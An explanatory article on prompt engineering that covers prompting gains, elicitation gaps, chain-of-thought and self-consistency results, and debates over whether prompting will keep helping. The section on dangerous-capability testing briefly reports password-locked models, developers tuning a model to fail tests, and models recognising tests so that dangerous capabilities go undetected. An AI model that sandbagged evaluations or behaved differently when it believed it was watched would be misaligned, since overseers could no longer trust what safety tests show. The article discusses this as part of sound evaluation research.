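# How far prompts can steer a language model, and whether prompting will keep yielding gains as models improve

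## What it means to steer a language model with a prompt

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. A prompt is the text someone gives it, including any instructions, examples and questions. Changing the prompt changes the output, sometimes greatly, without changing the model. Prompt engineering is the work of finding prompts that give better results. How much it can achieve, and whether it will keep helping as models improve, depends on how a prompt affects the model's computation and on the baseline used for comparison.

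### Tokens, context and weights

Software splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, before a language model processes it. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) describes how the model then generates text. It takes in a sequence of tokens and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. A program picks either the most probable token or a random one drawn according to the probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Repeating these steps produces essays and computer programs one token at a time.

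Let x stand for the text already there and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of a continuation y. The probability of the whole continuation is a product of the single steps:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given", and x, to its right, is the context, which is everything the model reads before producing its next token. Besides the prompt, the context may include documents, tool results and earlier turns of a conversation. The weights, which are the numbers set by training, determine the function p. A prompt steers the model by changing x without changing p, so its effect lasts only while it remains in the context. Fine-tuning is further training that changes the weights, and therefore the response to every possible x.

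Xiao and Zhu illustrate this with the sentence "John seems happy today." A model given only that sentence is likely to continue with another sentence about John. If the prompt also includes a question about whether the sentence is grammatically correct, followed by "Answer:", then "Yes" can become the most probable continuation. The same model will translate the sentence if the prompt includes a request for a Chinese translation. That request can also be written as a template that looks like computer code, with labelled fields for the two languages. These methods were fairly new when *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) surveyed them. Conventional supervised learning trains a model to predict an output from an input. The surveyed methods instead start from a general model of text and rewrite the input as a template with a blank, so that filling the blank yields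 the answer.

The context window limits how much text a model can take in at once, and a longer prompt is not necessarily better even when it fits. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide for developers that Anthropic published in September 2025, explains that n tokens form n² pairwise relationships, so ten times as much text makes a hundred times as many pairs. It also reports that models recall information from the context less accurately as it grows, though the decline is more gradual in some models than in others.

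### Base models, instruction-tuned models and reasoning models

A base model has only been pre-trained, which means it has been trained to predict the next token across billions or trillions of tokens of text. It treats a prompt as the start of a document and continues it, so when given only a question, it may answer or just as easily write more questions, as on an exam paper. Prompting a base model therefore means writing the beginning of a document whose natural continuation is the answer. Few-shot prompting does this by including worked examples of the task in the prompt, while zero-shot prompting includes none.

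Developers make an instruction-tuned model by fine-tuning a base model on instructions paired with good responses. Xiao and Zhu show a sample of such data that phrases the grammar question in three ways and includes requests for a story, a recipe and a short program. This variety helps the model handle instructions that weren't in the data. Tens or hundreds of thousands of examples are enough, or fewer if their quality is high. That is far less data than pre-training uses, which fits the common view that fine-tuning activates knowledge the model already had. A plain request usually works with such a model, so prompts no longer need to disguise the request as the start of a document. This fine-tuning also teaches the model to follow the system prompt, the standing instructions that whoever builds a product places before the user's messages.

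Reasoning models have had training that makes them write a long chain of thought without being asked. A chain of thought is a series of reasoning steps that a model writes out before its answer. The steps are tokens like any others, and once they exist they are part of the context for the answer. If r is a chain of thought and a is an answer, then

p(a | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) × p(a | x, r)

where the sum runs over every chain the model might write. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step helps, when it does help, by making useful chains more probable. In a reasoning model the training has already raised their probability whatever the prompt, so the same request has less left to add.

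The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes successful attempts more probable. According to *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, base models trained this way on mathematics problems learn to write out a full chain of thought. Training now supplies some of what a skilled user once had to put into the prompt. Long chains use more test-time compute, the computation a model uses when someone runs it on a task, which researchers usually count in tokens. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science to this kind of extra computation. It also observes that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training.

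### Steering behaviour and eliciting capability

People write prompts to steer a model's behaviour or to get a task right. When they steer behaviour, the prompt selects among several outputs the model could produce, for example by asking for a formal tone, a table instead of paragraphs, or the persona of a patient tutor. Prompting a model to get a task right, such as finding the bug in a program or the error in a proof, is a form of elicitation. Elicitation means getting a model to show a capability it has, whether by prompting, tools, computation or training. Most of the evidence about prompting gains concerns capability, partly because researchers can check answers against an answer key but have no equally simple test for tone.

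The two aims can interfere with each other. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) mentions a 2022 finding by Perez and colleagues that some models, now old, gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Those models could evidently give the better answers, but a detail irrelevant to the task made them less likely to do so.

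Greenblatt and colleagues propose two words for this difference. A model *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across inputs that are representative of the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. In their example, where the task is to translate single words from French into English, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator but could not include a French–English dictionary. They present the account as informal, but some such restriction is necessary. Otherwise the best prompt for any test would be the answer key, and every model able to copy would get full marks.

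### Prompting gain and elicitation gap

Let S(M, p, T) be the score of model M with prompt p on task T, for instance the percentage of questions that it answers correctly. Call the baseline prompt p₀; this is the plain prompt against which researchers compare a technique. Call the best prompt found so far p₁. A person may have found it by hand, or with a prompt optimiser, which is software that proposes, tests and revises prompts automatically. Then

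Prompting gain = S(M, p₁, T) − S(M, p₀, T)

with the same model and the same task in both terms. The result depends on p₀ as much as on p₁, and a clumsy baseline makes any technique look good. It also needs reading alongside prompt sensitivity, which is how much a score changes between prompts that mean the same thing. If harmless rewording moves the score by five points, a gain of three points from a new technique is weak evidence that the technique does anything.

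The second quantity compares what people have obtained with what was there to obtain. Let C(M, T) be the best score the model could reach on the task, its ceiling, and B(M, T) the best score that anyone has obtained from it by any method. Then

Elicitation gap = C(M, T) − B(M, T)

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, uses the term in its guide to such tests. Only B can be measured, because measuring C would require trying everything. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, different prompts of just twenty tokens, and prompts are only one of the means available. Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to show that a model *lacks* a capability, since a hard-to-find prompt might still bring it out. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a similar point, that there will always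 be another way to improve the score and so no clear point at which to stop elicitation. Every measured score is therefore a lower bound on the ceiling, unless it was inflated by lucky guesses or by test questions that leaked into the training data.

In a hypothetical example, a model scores 50% on a test with the baseline prompt and 58% with the best prompt anyone has found, so the prompting gain is 8 points. Someone then fine-tunes the model, and it scores 70%. If the training taught it nothing new, the original model's ceiling was at least 70%, and the elicitation gap was at least 12 points when the best score on record was 58%. The gap may have been larger, because the ceiling may be above 70%. The best score on record is now 70%, and the size of the remaining gap is again unknown.

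That condition may not hold. Greenblatt and colleagues note that very large fine-tuning runs can teach a model new capabilities, in which case the 70% is the score of a more capable model and is little evidence about the old one. Fine-tuning on a handful of examples is more plausibly elicitation than fine-tuning on millions. The 12-point difference also doesn't guarantee that some prompt would have reached 70%, since changing the weights may bring out capabilities that no reasonable prompt can.

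A shrinking prompting gain is therefore ambiguous. Suppose the next model scores 68% with the baseline prompt and 70% with the best prompt found, so the gain has fallen from 8 points to 2. The baseline prompt may now bring out nearly everything the model can do, or the model's ceiling may be 90% and the search may have missed much better prompts. Telling these cases apart requires other evidence about the ceiling.

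### The narrow and the wide sense of prompting

So far, prompting has mostly meant the choice of wording, examples and instructions. In a wider sense, it covers the whole context and also the harness, or scaffold, which is the program that feeds the model context, runs its tools and controls when it stops. The distinction hardly matters for a single question, but it matters a good deal for agents, which engineers at Anthropic define as language models that use tools autonomously in a loop. Each tool result adds text, and before every step a person or a program has to select what the model will read next. The engineers call this context engineering, and argue that it happens again at each step, whereas writing a prompt is a discrete task.

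Mei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models*, consider "prompt engineering" too narrow a term for what current systems require. They classify more than 1,400 papers and place prompt engineering under the retrieval and generation of context, one of three basic components. The other two are processing context, such as very long texts, and managing it, which includes memory and compression. Systems that use tools or several cooperating models build on all three.

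In the formula, much of this is still a choice of x, and one could fairly call it all prompting. But a harness can also do things that wording alone cannot, such as fetching a fact the model never learned, executing a program and returning the result, or running the model twenty times and keeping the best attempt. A score from such a system therefore reflects both the model and the harness. Greenblatt and colleagues' test of reasonableness is also awkward to apply here, because they rule out including a dictionary in a fair prompt, and a wide-sense system is meant to look up that kind of document.

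Whether prompting will keep yielding gains can therefore have different answers for the narrow and wide senses of prompting. Anthropic's engineers write in one guide that the exact formatting of prompts is probably becoming less important as models become more capable, but that careful management of the context will remain central. This is the judgement of practitioners at a company that sells these models, and they give no measurements to support it.

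### Why the question matters to people who test for dangerous capabilities

Companies and governments test models for abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping to make weapons. Testers who miss the best prompt may declare a dangerous model safe, whereas an ordinary user who misses it only loses some quality. If the test in the example above measured a dangerous skill and a score of 65% called for extra safeguards, the model would score below that threshold with both the baseline prompt and the best prompt found, but reach it after fine-tuning.

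METR (2024) recommends that testers estimate what a model could do with plausible enhancement, not only what it does as it stands. An employee or someone who steals the model could fine-tune it. Users of a widely available model will try many approaches, and it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompting and tooling might achieve. A developer might even have adjusted the model to fail the test. A companion report by METR (2024) suggests adding a safety margin for future enhancements.

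The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites evidence that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Elicitation here includes tools, scaffolds and repeated attempts as well as prompts, so the figure is not an estimate of what prompt wording alone can do.

A more recent difficulty is that the test itself is part of the context. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real deployment, and warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Even if a tester words every question well, a capable model may still score low if something else in the context reveals that it is being tested.

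## What can be varied in a prompt, and how the main techniques work

A prompt affects a language model's output only through x, the conditioning text in p(y | x). The writer can change the instruction, the layout, the examples or the role assigned to the model. The writer can also have the model produce part of x itself, by reasoning before it answers, splitting the task into steps or criticising a first draft. Another option is to leave x unchanged and sample several answers from the same distribution. Most of the named techniques date from 2020 to 2024, and researchers first tested them on models that are now obsolete, so the original results don't show how well the techniques work on recent models.

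### How many prompts there are

A vocabulary of V tokens allows Vⁿ prompts of length n, hence the 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of twenty tokens mentioned earlier.

Almost all of these strings are gibberish. A crude estimate of how many are not can be made from the perplexity of OpenAI's GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports a perplexity of 20.5 on a standard collection of English text, which means that predicting what came next was, on average, as uncertain as choosing among 20.5 equally likely options. Twenty such choices in a row give 20.5²⁰, or about 10²⁶, plausible texts. This calculation treats words and tokens as the same thing, so the exponent could easily be off by several, but it still leaves only about one in 10⁷⁴ of the original strings.

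Many of the remaining texts are paraphrases of each other, and most have nothing to do with any given task. Prompts can differ even less when they are compared only by test score, because a test of 1,000 questions has only 1,001 possible numbers of correct answers. An enormous number of prompts must therefore tie.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) show this clustering on a small scale in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They placed one of sixteen phrases at the start of the model's answer to arithmetic word problems from the MultiArith test. The model, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions called text-davinci-002, solved 17.7% of the problems with a plain zero-shot prompt. Nine phrases that encouraged reasoning, such as "Let's think about this logically", raised this to between 45.7% and 78.7%. The other seven, which were irrelevant or misleading, scored between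 9.3% and 18.8%. They included "Abrakadabra!" and a remark about a good restaurant. Whether the phrase encouraged reasoning mattered most, but wording also made a difference among the phrases that did. "Let's think" scored 57.5%, while "Let's think step by step" scored 78.7%.

The estimate of 10²⁶ leaves out gibberish prompts, some of which work although no person would think of writing them. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes an automatic search method called RLPrompt that often selects ungrammatical nonsense as the best prompt.

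### Instructions, layout and roles

As with the sentence about John, an instruction makes one kind of continuation more probable than the others. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (Loweimi, Daneshvar and colleagues, 2026) recommends writing a prompt as a specification for a piece of work, with up to eight parts: the goal, the context, the input material, the constraints, a role, the output format, the criteria for checking the result and the conditions for referring the matter to a person. If a part is missing, the model usually fills it in with a plausible default, which may not be what the user wanted. The tutorial doesn't measure the effect of this advice, but the advice is consistent with how conditioning works.

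More specific instructions aren't always better. Ajith and colleagues (2024), cited by Schulhoff and colleagues, found that when prompts already contained examples, generic instructions such as "Complete the following task", or no instructions at all, gave better results on classification and question answering than instructions written for the task.

The few words just before the answer can greatly affect a model's score. Kojima and colleagues tested text-davinci-002 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. The model scored 12.7% with a phrase that named the expected form of the answer, and 54.3% with "The answer is", which supplies no knowledge or reasoning. Guessing should get about half of such questions right, so the 12.7% probably means that many outputs weren't a usable yes or no.

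Layout covers the labels, separators and line breaks, the order of the parts and the format requested for the answer. These carry information for a model trained on existing documents. For example, the text after a question labelled "Q:" and then the label "A:" is usually an answer, so the labels alone make an answer more probable. Schulhoff and colleagues report some evidence that formats common in the training data work better, and a method called prompt mining searches large collections of text for them. They also report that one group found that asking for structured output, such as a table that a program can read, can make answers worse. A critic argued that the group's tests were flawed and that structure may even help. According to a study cited by Loweimi and colleagues, models use material best when it is at the beginning or end of a long context and worst when it is in the middle.

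Role prompting adds a sentence such as "You are an experienced lawyer". In the training data, text by lawyers differs from other text in vocabulary, tone and subject, so the sentence should make output with those features more probable. Why it would also make the output more accurate is less clear. Schulhoff and colleagues find that roles can improve open-ended writing and may in some cases raise test scores. Loweimi and colleagues cite a study of 162 personas, four families of models and 2,410 factual questions, in which adding a persona did not improve accuracy. They suggest spelling out what the role implies. For example, a request to review a business plan as a finance director leaves the criteria open, so the prompt could specify cash discipline, downside risk and implementation cost. Those criteria shape the review more than the job title does, so the title could probably be left out.

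### Examples

An arithmetic problem shows what examples can add to a prompt. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have now? A zero-shot prompt might consist of this problem followed by "The answer is". The model then has to write the number next, so it must get to 9 without writing any intermediate steps.

A few-shot prompt puts solved problems before the new question. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a problem about a man who has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, followed by the statement that the answer is 11. Given that example, the model incorrectly answered 27 to the apple problem. It copied the form of the solved answer, a single sentence containing a number, but the example showed no method for reaching it.

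Examples often help even when they show only form, as Brown and colleagues found when they introduced few-shot prompting on a large scale. They tested GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, or weights, without changing any of them. They gave the model each task with no examples, one example or as many as would fit into its context window of 2,048 tokens, usually 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. On WebQuestions, another such test, its score rose from 14.4% with no examples to 41.5% with many. Brown and colleagues suggest that examples helped much more on WebQuestions because its questions or the style of its answers were unlike most of GPT-3's training data.

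"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also reports results on LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in a plain passage indicates that exactly one word is missing, so a model also gives probability to longer continuations. Several examples in a fill-in-the-blank format make the requirement clear, and they raised the score from 76.2% with no examples to 86.4%. A single example lowered it to 72.5%, perhaps because one case isn't enough to establish the pattern.

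Researchers disagree about whether a model learns anything from examples or only identifies which of its existing skills to use. Brown and colleagues asked GPT-3 to restore words with random punctuation inserted between the letters. It succeeded 8.3% of the time without examples and 67.2% of the time with a hundred. They took this as a sign of real learning, since the task is artificial and unlikely to occur in the training data. But GPT-3 almost never reversed the letters of a word correctly, however many examples it had. Schulhoff and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Min and colleagues in which examples with wrong answers did little harm. Wrong answers should do more harm if the model is learning the task from them, so this result suggests that examples mainly show the format and the kind of answer. Other studies found substantial harm from wrong answers, so how much a model learns from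 examples seems to depend on the task and the model.

The examples in a prompt can be chosen and ordered in many ways. A pool of 100 solved problems allows 100 × 99 × … × 93, or about 7.5 × 10¹⁵, ordered selections of eight. Examples similar to the new question usually help more, though a varied set sometimes does better. Showing ten positive reviews and two negative ones may bias the model towards calling the next review positive. Reordering the same examples also changes the prompt and can affect the answer. Wei and colleagues cite a case where reordering moved GPT-3's accuracy on a two-way sentiment test from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%. One cause they mention is that a run of examples from the same category biases the next answer.

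More examples generally help, but Kojima and colleagues found that text-davinci-002 scored 33.7% on MultiArith with two answer-only examples and 33.8% with eight. Many-shot prompting, which uses hundreds or thousands of examples, became practical when context windows grew far beyond 2,048 tokens. Schulhoff and colleagues, citing Agarwal and colleagues (2024) among others, report that long-context models keep scoring higher as examples are added, though the gains vary by task and model.

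### Chains of thought

In tests by Brown and colleagues, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt got every two-digit addition right, but only 21.3% of problems such as 9 × (7 + 5), which combine two operations on single digits. The model had difficulty joining steps together, and chain-of-thought prompting helps by letting it write the steps down.

Wei and colleagues did so by rewriting the example answers to show the steps before the result. For the tennis ball problem, the steps are that there are five balls to start with, that two cans of three make six more, and that 5 + 6 = 11. Given this example and the apple problem, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 apples remained, that 3 + 6 = 9, and that the answer was 9. In the notation used earlier, the model first writes a chain of steps r and then draws the answer from p(a | x, r), instead of drawing it directly from p(a | x). Once r contains "3 +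 6 = 9", producing the answer is little more than copying.

The main experiment tested a prompt with eight such examples, written by hand, on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 17.9% of the problems with ordinary examples and 56.9% with examples that included reasoning. The previous best result was 55%, from a fine-tuned GPT-3 paired with a second model that checked its solutions. That system needed thousands of examples and two rounds of training.

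Wei and colleagues also tested three other explanations for the gain, using LaMDA, an older Google model that scored 6.5% with ordinary examples and 14.3% with reasoning. To test whether the gain came from extra computation, since every additional token gives the model another pass over the text, they used examples that led it to write a row of dots instead of the reasoning, and it scored 6.4%. To test whether the reasoning merely brought up relevant knowledge, they had the model write it after the answer, and it scored 6.1%. Writing only the equation scored 5.4%, apparently because the problems were too hard to turn into an equation in one step, though equations alone did help on easier tests. The results support the simple account that the model uses the intermediate statements to reach the answer.

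The technique helped only in large models. These are the GSM8K scores from Wei and colleagues:

| Model | Parameters | Ordinary examples | Examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
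| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" reports that writing out reasoning steps before the answer starts to help at around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps, and a model that follows bad reasoning can do worse than one that answers directly. The threshold is only approximate even in the paper's own results, since the technique tripled PaLM's score at 62 billion parameters but raised LaMDA's by only 2.5 points at 68 billion. It is also based on three families of models from 2022, none of which had the training that produces today's reasoning models.

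The benefit also depended on the kind of task. On the easiest arithmetic problems, which take one step, PaLM scored 94.1% with or without the reasoning. Loweimi and colleagues cite a later analysis of more than 100 studies that found large gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic, and much smaller gains in common sense and factual knowledge.

Wei and colleagues described the method as fairly robust to who wrote the examples, but they also recorded exceptions. On a task of tracking whether a coin was heads up after several flips, the model scored 99.6% with one person's examples and 71.4% with another's, against about 50% without reasoning. When they tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items, two of them failed to write a prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly. From the first two attempts alone, they might have concluded that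 the model lacked the ability.

Later in 2022, Kojima and colleagues showed that the examples weren't strictly necessary. Their method uses two prompts. The first is the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model responds with its reasoning. The second repeats all of that text and adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is", which the model completes. For the apples, the reasoning would ideally contain the same two sums as before, but the model would have to come up with the format itself. Besides the gain on MultiArith described above, the method raised text-davinci-002's score on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. PaLM improved by similar amounts. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%, in part because the model sometimes chose several options when the question allowed only one.

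Eight worked examples still did better, with 93.0% on MultiArith, but they had to suit the task. When Kojima and colleagues used worked examples from CommonsenseQA for the arithmetic problems, the score was only 27.0%, far below the five-word phrase's score.

### Sampling and voting

A single chain can go wrong at any step. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, therefore had the model write many chains for the same prompt and took the most common final answer. Earlier experiments had always chosen the most probable next token, which produces the same chain every time. This method picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the chains differ. If a₁ to aₘ are the answers from m chains, the chosen answer is

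â = argmaxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

where 1(aᵢ = a) equals 1 if chain i gave the answer a and 0 otherwise. The sum counts the votes for a, and argmax selects the answer with the most votes.

Voting can work because an answer's share of the votes estimates its total probability across all chains of reasoning, p(a | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) × p(a | x, r), whereas a single run follows only one chain r. Suppose, with invented figures, that chains for the apple problem end in the correct answer, 9, with a probability of 40%, in 27 with 25% and in 3 with 20%, while the rest are scattered. One random chain is then right 40% of the time, but among forty chains about 16 will give 9 and about 10 will give 27, so 9 will usually win. Voting relies on wrong chains ending in different answers. If 27 were instead the most likely answer, at 45%, voting would favour it, and taking more samples would make that error more certain.

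Wang and colleagues used forty chains and the same examples as Wei and colleagues. PaLM's score on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%, and that of code-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model for programming, from 60.1% to 78.0%. UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Voting requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or options in a multiple-choice test, and forty chains take about forty times as much computation as one. Voting keeps the prompt x the same and only increases the number of draws, so strictly its gains belong with those of test-time compute and the harness, though surveys of prompting usually include it.

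### Splitting a task and revising an answer

A program can make the model solve a problem in steps by using a separate prompt for each step, rather than relying on the model to divide the problem within one answer. In least-to-most prompting, the first prompt asks the model to list simpler sub-problems without solving them. Each later prompt asks for the solution to one sub-problem and includes the solutions so far. In the apples example, the first sub-problem would be how many remained after lunch. With the answer, 3, in its context, the model would then only have to add two small numbers. Each step involves a shorter and more relevant question, and a person or a program can check the result before going on. However, a bad division at the start affects every later step.

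Other software can also carry out some of the steps. In program-of-thoughts prompting, the model writes its reasoning as computer code, which an interpreter runs to obtain the answer. This removes arithmetic errors but not misunderstandings of the problem. Wei and colleagues similarly used a calculator to redo the arithmetic in PaLM's chains of thought. The score on GSM8K rose only from 56.9% to 58.6%, which suggests that arithmetic caused few of the errors.

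Revision puts a complete draft into the context. In Self-Refine, the model answers, a second prompt asks it for feedback on the answer, and a third asks for an improved version. The user can repeat the feedback and improvement steps as many times as they want. In chain-of-verification, the model writes questions that would expose mistakes in its draft, answers each one, and then revises. Revision could help because checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding it. For example, substituting a number into an equation takes less work than solving the equation. A prompt that asks for faults also makes the model more likely to write about faults than to continue in the direction of the draft.

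Asking a model to criticize its own answer may not help, because the critic is the same model that made the mistake. Wang and colleagues tried weighting each vote by the probability that PaLM gave to the whole chain of reasoning. This scored 74.1%, no better than the 74.4% from a plain count, because PaLM gave nearly equal probabilities to right and wrong solutions. They concluded that it could not distinguish well between the two. Kojima and colleagues noticed that their model sometimes reached the right answer, kept writing unnecessary steps and ended with a wrong one. An instruction to reconsider could make this more common. These objections are much weaker when the feedback comes from outside the model, for instance from running a program and reading the error message.

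### How many techniques there really are

Schulhoff and colleagues systematically searched the literature, found 1,565 relevant papers, and identified 58 text-based prompting techniques in them. They sort the techniques into six groups: zero-shot, few-shot, thought generation, decomposition, ensembling and self-criticism. Most of the techniques are variations on a few methods.

| Move | Some of the named techniques | What varies |
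|---|---|---|
| Reword the instruction or question | Role, style and emotion prompting; re-reading; Rephrase and Respond | The words added or repeated, and who rewrites them |
| Choose or create examples | K-nearest neighbour; Vote-K; self-generated examples | How a program picks or writes the examples |
| Ask for reasoning | Zero-shot chain of thought; Plan-and-Solve; Thread-of-Thought; step-back prompting | The wording of the request |
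| Show reasoning in examples | Few-shot chain of thought; Auto-CoT; contrastive chain of thought | Who writes the chains, and whether some are deliberately wrong |
| Split the task | Least-to-most; decomposed prompting; Tree-of-Thought | Whether the steps form a line or a branching search |
| Criticise and revise | Self-Refine; chain-of-verification; Self-Calibration | What the model checks, and what happens afterwards |
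| Sample and combine | Self-consistency; demonstration ensembling; universal self-consistency | What differs between runs, and how the answers become one |

Re-reading, for example, means stating the question twice. Plan-and-Solve replaces "Let's think step by step" with a longer sentence about understanding the problem and making a plan. Auto-CoT uses the step-by-step phrase to have a model write the kind of worked examples that Wei and colleagues wrote by hand. Other techniques combine several methods. Complexity-based prompting selects difficult examples, includes their reasoning, samples several chains of reasoning and counts votes only from the longer ones. The 58 techniques therefore represent far fewer independent ways to improve an answer, and few of them are widely used. Most citations in papers on prompting are to few-shot and chain-of-thought prompting. *PromptBench* (Zhu, Zhao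 and colleagues, 2023) describes a library of tests that included only six methods, two of which were the few-shot and zero-shot forms of chain of thought.

Techniques overlap, so their separate gains can't be added together. Kojima and colleagues inserted "Let's think step by step" into the eight worked examples and retested text-davinci-002. It scored 92.8% on MultiArith, compared with 93.0% for the examples alone, and 51.5% on GSM8K, compared with 48.7%. On MultiArith, the phrase had added 61 points when used with a bare question, but it added nothing when the examples already led the model to reason. Voting, which works differently, still helped when combined with the phrase, raising PaLM's score on GSM8K from 43.0% to 70.1%.

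## Three views of where prompting gains are going

People who build and study language models disagree about the future of prompting. Some expect prompting gains to fade as models improve, some believe large gains remain untapped, and some expect the gains to move from the wording of a prompt to the rest of the context. More than one of these views can be right, because people often mean different things by "prompting".

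### Gains fade

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known forecast in a conversation with the investor Reid Hoffman, who published it as *AI for the Next Era*. The podcast directory Chartable dates the recording to August 2022. According to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Video Highlight's summary of the video, he predicted that prompt engineering would be unnecessary in five years, which would be August 2027, because people would use ordinary language, typed or spoken, for everything. He hoped that results would depend on the quality of people's ideas and on knowing what they want, not on adding a magic word to the end of a prompt. According to Analytics India Magazine, he reasoned that prompt engineering exists only because of temporary limitations in the models, and that later models will understand what users want.

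The argument's premises are that developers find out which prompts work and train the next model to behave as if it had received them, and that better models infer what a user wants from less text. If both are true, the baseline prompt p₀ gradually achieves what once required the best prompt p₁, and the prompting gain shrinks towards zero.

Chain of thought is the clearest case of a prompting technique that developers trained into models. *Towards AI-Native Software Engineering (SE 3.0)* (2024), a research agenda for programming with AI, describes OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, as not needing prompt engineering "by construction", and warns that the extra words confuse such models. It also suggests a more general approach, collecting users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and using them to improve future responses. The same plain prompt would then get better answers over time, without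 users having to learn anything.

The premise about intent is easiest to see in the older experiments. GPT-3 did better on LAMBADA with several examples largely because they made clear that exactly one word was missing. A model that understands a one-sentence request for the missing word needs the examples less. Acar, in *AI Prompt Engineering Isn't the Future*, expects future systems to grasp natural language more intuitively and so need less meticulous prompts, although he also quotes Altman calling prompt engineering an "amazingly high-leveraged skill". Both judgements can be right if the leverage is temporary. *Beyond Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that models such as GPT-4 can write effective prompts themselves when asked. A user could then start with a rough request and let the model work out the details.

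In The Decoder's *Prompt engineering is "a bug, not a feature"*, Logan Kilpatrick, who managed OpenAI's developer relations, estimates that a specific prompt sometimes improves performance by 5%. He predicts that the effort needed for good results will fall by a factor of ten, at which point special prompts would no longer be worth the trouble. The article contrasts this with Medprompt, an elaborate prompting method that raised GPT-4's accuracy on MedQA, a test of medical questions, by about 8%, to above 90%. According to the article, such a method will matter less once a model scores well over 90% with a plain prompt.

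That reasoning is correct for MedQA, but the smaller gains partly reflect the limited range of any test. A technique that removes 40% of a model's errors adds 8 points when the plain prompt scores 80%, but only 2 when the plain prompt scores 95%. On a harder test, the same technique might add 8 points again. To show that gains are fading, researchers would need to find them shrinking on tasks that the newer models still often get wrong.

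More recent statements are less sweeping than Altman's. Lennart Meincke, a Wharton School researcher, helped test expert personas and found no consistent benefit. He told Penn Today that people had expected personas to help a great deal when language models first came out, but that "it matters less today". *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) suggests that prompt engineering may be a temporary practice that will give way to writing clear instructions, which anyone can do. The paper calls this speculation, and it tested only the school-level word problems in GSM8K. It adds that the result might differ in other areas, such as coding, where detailed constraints might still help advanced models.

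The short life of individual tricks, which people sometimes cite in support of this view, is weaker evidence than it seems. *Prompting AI Art* (2023), a study of people who write prompts for image generators, calls prompt engineering a "perishable skill" because practitioners have to learn new tricks each time a developer updates a model. If every update brings new tricks that work, prompting still yields gains. Those gains fade only if the new tricks help less than the ones they replace.

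### Large gains remain untapped

The opposite view is that prompting will keep yielding gains. There are about 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of twenty tokens, so the best one found so far is only the best of a tiny sample. People also kept getting better results from past models long after their release, as they discovered better ways to use them. Finally, prompts can draw more out of a more capable model. An instruction to plan a long piece of work may be valuable to a model that can carry out the plan, though it is useless to one that can't.

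Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made the most detailed case from history. They reviewed what they call post-training enhancements, which are techniques applied to a model after its initial development. These fall into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, methods for choosing among several solutions, and better data for fine-tuning. Since ten extra points on one test may mean something quite different from ten points on another, they converted every improvement into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with an amount of computation C reaches a score with the enhancement, and an otherwise similar model would need C′ to reach that score without it, then

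Compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 therefore means that the enhancement helped as much on that test as five times the training compute would have.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They looked in published results for a small model with the enhancement that beat a larger one without it. On GSM8K, for example, PaLM with 62 billion parameters and worked reasoning in its examples scored higher than PaLM with 540 billion parameters and ordinary examples. Google trained both on the same amount of text, so the training compute was proportional to the number of parameters, and the gain was about 540 / 62, or 9. The same method gives these results for a selection of techniques:

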